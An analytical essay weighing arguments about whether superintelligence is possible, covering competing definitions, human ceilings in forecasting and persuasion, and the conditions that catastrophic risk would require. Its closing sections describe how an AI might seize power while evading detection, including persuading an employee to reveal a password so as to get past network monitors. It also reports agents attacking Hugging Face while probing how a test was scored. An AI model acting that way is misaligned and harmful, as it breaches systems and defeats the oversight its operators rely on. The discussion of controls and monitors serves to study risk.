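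Goldfeder and colleagues also reject Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as infeasible, arguing that no system with finite resources could be very good at such a vast range of tasks. But the Legg–Hutter score gives most of its weight to simple environments, so a system can score high without being good at everything.

The paper's strongest argument is the practical one, that an AI with limited resources that has to fold both proteins and laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either task. This seems likely if all the systems have the same resources, but it doesn't tell us how large the difference would be, an objection *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* makes to such arguments. The paper allows an important exception for a general system that sends each task to a specialized part. Such a system might fold proteins as well as the specialist by using the same method.

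Goldfeder and colleagues therefore don't share Hoel's view that trade-offs make a superhuman system impossible to build. The machine they hope for could learn to outperform humans at every task on Hoel's list, although it might not be able to do them all at the same time. How much that matters depends on how fast it learns. If it needs an hour to become superhuman at a new job, it can take on almost any job with an hour's notice, but it couldn't land a plane that has to be down in ten minutes unless it had already learned to fly.

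## Superintelligence defined without universal dominance

Most people who expect or fear superintelligence, like Goldfeder and colleagues, don't require it to win everywhere at once. Hoel does, and in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* he describes a "true superintelligence" as all-knowing and all-seeing. Whether his argument applies to other definitions of superintelligence depends on whom the machine has to beat, in which environments, and by how much.

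### Four definitions

The statistician I. J. Good gave an early and influential definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This compares the machine with individual people, and only in intellectual activities, so the machine doesn't have to hunt better than an orca.

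No machine could meet even this definition if it is read literally. Noughts and crosses is an intellectual activity, and no machine can far surpass a careful child at it, because the child can always force a draw. Yudkowsky avoids the problem in *Superintelligent*, a 2016 entry for the online encyclopedia Arbital, by grading performance in each domain, or class of problems. A machine is "strongly superhuman" if it beats all humans by a significant margin, "weakly superhuman" if it beats all of them most of the time and most of them all of the time, and "optimal" if nothing could do better. A superintelligence must be either strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. It would be optimal at noughts and crosses, though Yudkowsky adds that it might find a way to sabotage the other player in a real game.

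This definition has a small gap for machines that score just below the best possible. Suppose the best possible score in some domain is 0.98, the best person gets 0.96 and the machine gets 0.97. The machine is neither optimal nor far ahead of the best person, so it fails the definition, however well it does in other domains. Changing "optimal" to "nearly optimal" would fix this.

Yudkowsky also describes a superintelligence as a system whose mistakes people can't point out in advance. It might misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but we couldn't say beforehand that its estimate would be 10% too low. Likewise, if we expect it to follow one plan but can think of another that would achieve its goals better, our expectation is probably wrong. This standard avoids the problem of the two doors. A lottery winner ends up richer than a machine that didn't buy a ticket, but nobody could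 have known beforehand which ticket to buy, so Yudkowsky's standard doesn't count the winner's luck against the machine, whereas Hoel's would.

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The words "virtually" and "of interest" both allow exceptions.

Genewein and colleagues give the most demanding definition of the four. Their system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must finish in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that would be 200,000 person-years of work in at most one year. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence first and let it solve the problem.

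| Definition | Compared with | Environments | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Intrinsic Perspective (Hoel's superorganism) | Every living species | Every possible environment | Any lead |
| Good | Any one person | All intellectual activities | Far ahead |
| Bostrom | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly ahead |
| Yudkowsky | All humans | All cognitive domains | A significant lead, or the best possible score |
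| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks of human interest | Better results in a tenth of the time |

Good, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Genewein's team all define superintelligence by comparison with people. A machine could lose to Stockfish at chess and reproduce more slowly than bacteria and still qualify under the first three definitions. Genewein's definition lets the human experts use the chess engines of 2010, which already beat every human player, so the machine would have to beat those engines too, perhaps by running a newer one. None of the four definitions requires a machine to beat every existing agent in every environment. The proof that no agent dominates all others therefore doesn't rule out a machine that meets any of these definitions, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one.

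Hoel himself comes close to granting this. Below his essay, he tells a reader that an AI with superhuman ability would be "worth taking as a serious threat" if it worked around the clock, never aged, and processed a million times more information than any group of people. He doesn't call this superintelligence, but it might well meet Bostrom's definition. The reader also asked how an "effectively infinite" AI would differ from one ten orders of magnitude smarter than us, and for most practical purposes it's hard to see a difference.

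### Counting domains

To apply a definition that says "all", we need a list of domains, and for "virtually all" we also need weights. Suppose a machine is far ahead of people in 19 domains out of 20 and behind in laboratory science. It leads in 95% of domains, which sounds like virtually all. If we split laboratory science into ten subjects, it leads in 19 out of 29, or 66%, though the machine hasn't changed.

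Even a definition that covers "all" domains depends on how the many different problems within each domain are weighted. KataGo, a Go program, beats the best human players in ordinary games but often loses to the cyclic attack, which people can learn. It is strongly superhuman if opponents rarely use the attack, and perhaps only weakly superhuman if they often do.

Genewein and colleagues suggest limiting the Legg–Hutter score to tasks of current and future human interest, by excluding all other tasks or giving them less weight. Excluding them would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. It would also tie the definition to interests that change. A list of interesting tasks written in 1900, for example, would have left out debugging software.

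### A limit far above us

The main reply to Hoel accepts that intelligence has limits and involves trade-offs, but denies that the limits must be near the human level. A reader made this point in a comment on The Intrinsic Perspective by comparing intelligence with speed. Usain Bolt's top speed was about 12 metres per second. The Parker Solar Probe has passed the Sun at about 192 kilometres per second, some 15,000 times faster, and light is about 1,500 times faster still. The speed of light is a limit, but machines can still be much faster than people. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a supernova isn't infinitely hot, but a flame-retardant suit still wouldn't protect someone who walked into one.

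These comparisons show that a limit can be far away, but they don't show that the limit on intelligence is. We know how fast light is and how fast people run, but we have no comparable measurements for intelligence. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) thinks no machine will ever break the laws of physics or compute something that no Turing machine can. Both limits are very general, and we can't work out from them how much better than a person a machine could be at chemistry or politics.

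Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers whether humans are already near the maximum possible intelligence. His theory implies a maximum, AIXI's score, so intelligence measured this way can't grow without limit. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and Hutter knows of no good argument that the series should end with us. But behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to make sense given what the person wanted, so people may be better at achieving their goals than they seem. Hutter doubts that we are close to the maximum but says he can't rule it out.

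Hutter suggests that even near the maximum, among agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead might determine which of them survives or holds power. He compares this to a race decided by a split second, though he calls the analogy weak. Suppose two agents each have to carry out a 100-step plan, and any mistake ruins it. If one gets each step right 99% of the time and the other 99.9%, the first completes the plan 37% of the time and the second 90%.

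So whether somebody is "near the ceiling" depends partly on the scale, and a suitable formula can make a small difference look large. Hutter notes that if I is a score between 0 and 1, then 1/(1 − I) grows without limit as I approaches 1. A chess program that scores 0.999 would get 1,000 on the new scale, and one that scores 0.9999 would get 10,000, though neither would play any better than before. A difference in scores matters only if it affects something we care about, such as whether a plan works.

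A system could also surpass people by thinking faster. Hutter points out that agents that make the best possible decisions can differ only in speed and information. Kaura, in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, discusses what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence, a mind no cleverer than the smartest people but faster by several orders of magnitude. Hoel's trade-offs between abilities don't rule out such a mind, since it could have the same mixture of abilities as a person. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in less than nine hours, though it would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for people to reply.

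### Supersized machines

On 1 April 2017, a few weeks before Kelly's essay came out, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues published *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody of arguments that superhuman AI is impossible. They offer seven "proofs" that no machine can ever be larger than a human, and concede in a footnote that some systems, such as lamp posts, already exceed us in narrow dimensions.

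A cargo ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so we can call it larger without choosing a measure. This is a counterexample to the proof closest to Kelly's argument, in which "human-level largeness" has no meaning because size can be measured by height, weight, volume or countless other quantities, and any machine will supposedly be larger than us by some measures and smaller by others. Kelly's point that intelligence has many dimensions has the same weakness.

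Another proof resembles Landgrebe and Smith's argument about complex systems. Its premise is that nobody fully understands how a fertilized egg grows into an adult, and its conclusion is that nobody can build anything larger than an adult. The conclusion doesn't follow, because shipbuilders make larger things without understanding human growth. Similarly, AI developers may not need a complete model of the brain.

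The parody fits Hoel less well because none of the seven proofs involves a trade-off, but we can add one. Doubling an animal's height, length and width makes it eight times as heavy but gives its legs only four times the cross-section. Large animals therefore need proportionally thicker legs, which is one reason no animal is both as heavy as an elephant and as agile as a cat. Despite this trade-off, elephants are much larger than we are. So Hoel needs evidence of where trade-offs in intelligence start to matter, as well as evidence that they exist.

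A parody can show that a form of argument is unreliable, but the argument's conclusion may still be true of superintelligence. We know machines can be larger than people because we have seen ships, but nobody has seen a machine that meets Genewein's definition.

### People and their machines

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of superintelligence for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call it "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They think the important question is power, the ability to change one's environment, and they see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who have its help.

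Garfinkel and colleagues had mocked a similar claim eight years earlier. In one of their mock proofs, they argue that no machine can be larger than the same machine together with a human. This is true of size, because adding a person always adds weight, but it isn't always true of performance. A chess novice who sometimes overrules Stockfish plays worse than Stockfish does alone. People with AI do at least as well as the AI alone only if they know when to leave a decision to it.

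Genewein and colleagues considered defining superintelligence as a system that does practically as well alone as with a large group of people. They chose the comparison with experts instead, partly because the rejected definition might be even harder to meet if people could keep improving the results far into the superhuman range. But the rejected definition does describe a machine for which Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison would no longer favour people. That comparison also assumes that the AI helps, whereas arguments about catastrophic risk concern an AI that works against us.

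### Human ceilings in forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor also have a more specific objection, which is the best answer to the analogy with the speed of light. They accept that machines far surpass people at chess, but they think this happens in relatively few real-world tasks. In many others, they argue, chance makes some errors unavoidable, and trained people already perform close to the best possible level. For example, they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

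The Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts, illustrates what a limit on performance means. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a candidate has a 30% chance of winning, given everything anyone can find out. A forecaster who says 30% gets 0.21 on average, and one who says 40% gets 0.22. Even a superintelligence couldn't improve on the 0.21 average with the same information.

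A machine might have more information, though. Suppose it reads every local news report and can divide candidates like this one into two equal groups, where those in one group each have a 10% chance of winning and those in the other have a 50% chance. Its average score falls to 0.17. So a machine may be able to beat the best possible score for someone who has read a few national newspapers.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute compared language models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. On its benchmark, where lower scores are better, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute estimated that if models kept improving at the same rate, they would catch up around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The comparison predates the models of 2026, so it can't be used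 to determine who is ahead now.

Machines would have to clearly outperform people, not just match them, to prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong. If people are already near the limit, we should expect machines to reach the same level and then improve very little. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical post on LessWrong, says that events have falsified Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion or soon will. The 2025 figures for forecasting don't support so strong a claim.

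A small lead could still be valuable. Someone who wins 51% of even-money bets has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 equal bets. A machine can make far more forecasts than a person, so it could profit from a lead that hardly shows in an average score.

### Human ceilings in persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is more recent and counts more heavily against a human ceiling. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. In the first, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about a neutral topic.

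The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The second group in the table came from the top tenth of a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned after spending eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

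| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved listeners by about 13 points in the first experiment, more than 1.5 times as much as the elite debaters did. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's, so people can't be near the ceiling for this kind of persuasion.

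Another part of the study partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg's team made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from supplying more information faster, and people may be close to the limit of how persuasive 50 words can be. But AI doesn't have to write at human speed outside an experiment, so its advantage is still real in ordinary use.

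The study's scope is narrower than its headline result suggests. All the conversations were in text, so the study didn't test the effect of a canvasser's face or voice. Each conversation had only one persuader, whereas voters in an election hear from rival campaigns. Even with the AI, only 48% of those who initially opposed a proposal ended up supporting it.

The policy experiments also don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about getting people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg's fourth experiment comes a little closer because it involved real money. The AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children. But people have less reason to resist donating to a well-known charity than giving a stranger their password. They may be much harder to persuade when they have a strong reason to resist, and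 an AI's advantage could be smaller in those cases.

### What risk arguments require

Arguments for catastrophic risk don't require a machine that is better than us at everything. Good's best-known argument is that a machine better than us at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one, and so on. The argument relies only on the machine's skill at designing machines, so it would still hold if the machine were worse than us at something else, such as poetry. Yudkowsky says that most problems in making AI safe should first appear before full superintelligence, which is usually sufficient for them to arise but rarely necessary.

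Kaura proposes counting only the skills that help an agent predict and influence the real world. The relevant environments are those where people compete for power, such as computer networks, markets, elections, laboratories and battlefields. An agent far better than humans in these environments and worse in all others would fail most definitions of superintelligence but could still be extremely dangerous. Being worse at some skills might even help it to be better at others. A reader of Hoel's essay suggested that an AI could give up throwing stones accurately at mammoths to get better at predicting the stock market.

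But being better at these skills on average isn't enough. Several things would have to be true of the environments:

1. Skill has to matter more than luck and starting position. Hoel's example of the chess player with only a king and pawns shows how a much better player can lose.
2. Success in one contest has to help in the next, as when stolen money pays for more computers.
3. The losing side must be unable to recover in time. If people can restore their systems from backups and shut the machine down, it has to win again and again.
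4. The machine has to reach enough of these environments to act in them, and its goals have to conflict with ours.

Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage also depends on whether the attacker needs only one weak point or has to avoid notice for a long time. Suppose a company has 20 entry points to its network and stops 95% of attacks on each. If the chances are independent, an attacker who tries each one once gets in 64% of the time. Now suppose a machine's plan to seize power has 20 steps, and the machine avoids detection at each step 95% of the time. If the chances are again independent, it completes all 20 steps undetected only 36% of the time, and a single detection may be enough to stop it.

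An incident in July 2026 shows that AI agents can break into a real organization without being superintelligent. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack within days. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The attack is therefore evidence that computer networks meet some of the conditions, but not that the agents were seeking power or could have kept it.

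### What could prevent it

Hoel expects specialists to outcompete any generalist. If he is right about the environments that matter here, narrow systems for detecting fraud or intrusions could restrain a more general machine. They should work best where each system can monitor the whole attack. They work less well against a plan that combines several skills. For example, if a machine persuades an employee to reveal a password and then logs in normally, a program that examines only network traffic may detect nothing wrong. The general machine can also use specialized tools itself.

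Institutions can deny it the first and third conditions. A bank that holds every large transfer for two days gives its staff time to check, however fast the thief thinks. If two people must approve an order to a laboratory, a machine has to deceive both of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organizations, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they recommend resilience for dealing with potentially catastrophic risks. Their approach doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is possible, but it requires institutions to accept delays and extra costs that their competitors may not.

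Defenders can use AI too. Genewein and colleagues expect that as AI gets cheaper, both attackers and defenders will use much more of it in areas such as cybersecurity. Since only the difference between the two sides counts, an AI far better than any unaided person might have little advantage over people with a comparable AI. All four definitions measure an AI's performance against unaided humans, which would then be a poor guide to the danger.

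This protection fails if one system gets far ahead of the rest, or if the defenders' AI doesn't serve their interests. Many organizations may use copies of the same few models. A training fault that makes one copy act against its users could affect the others, and an attack that works on one defender would probably work on all of them.
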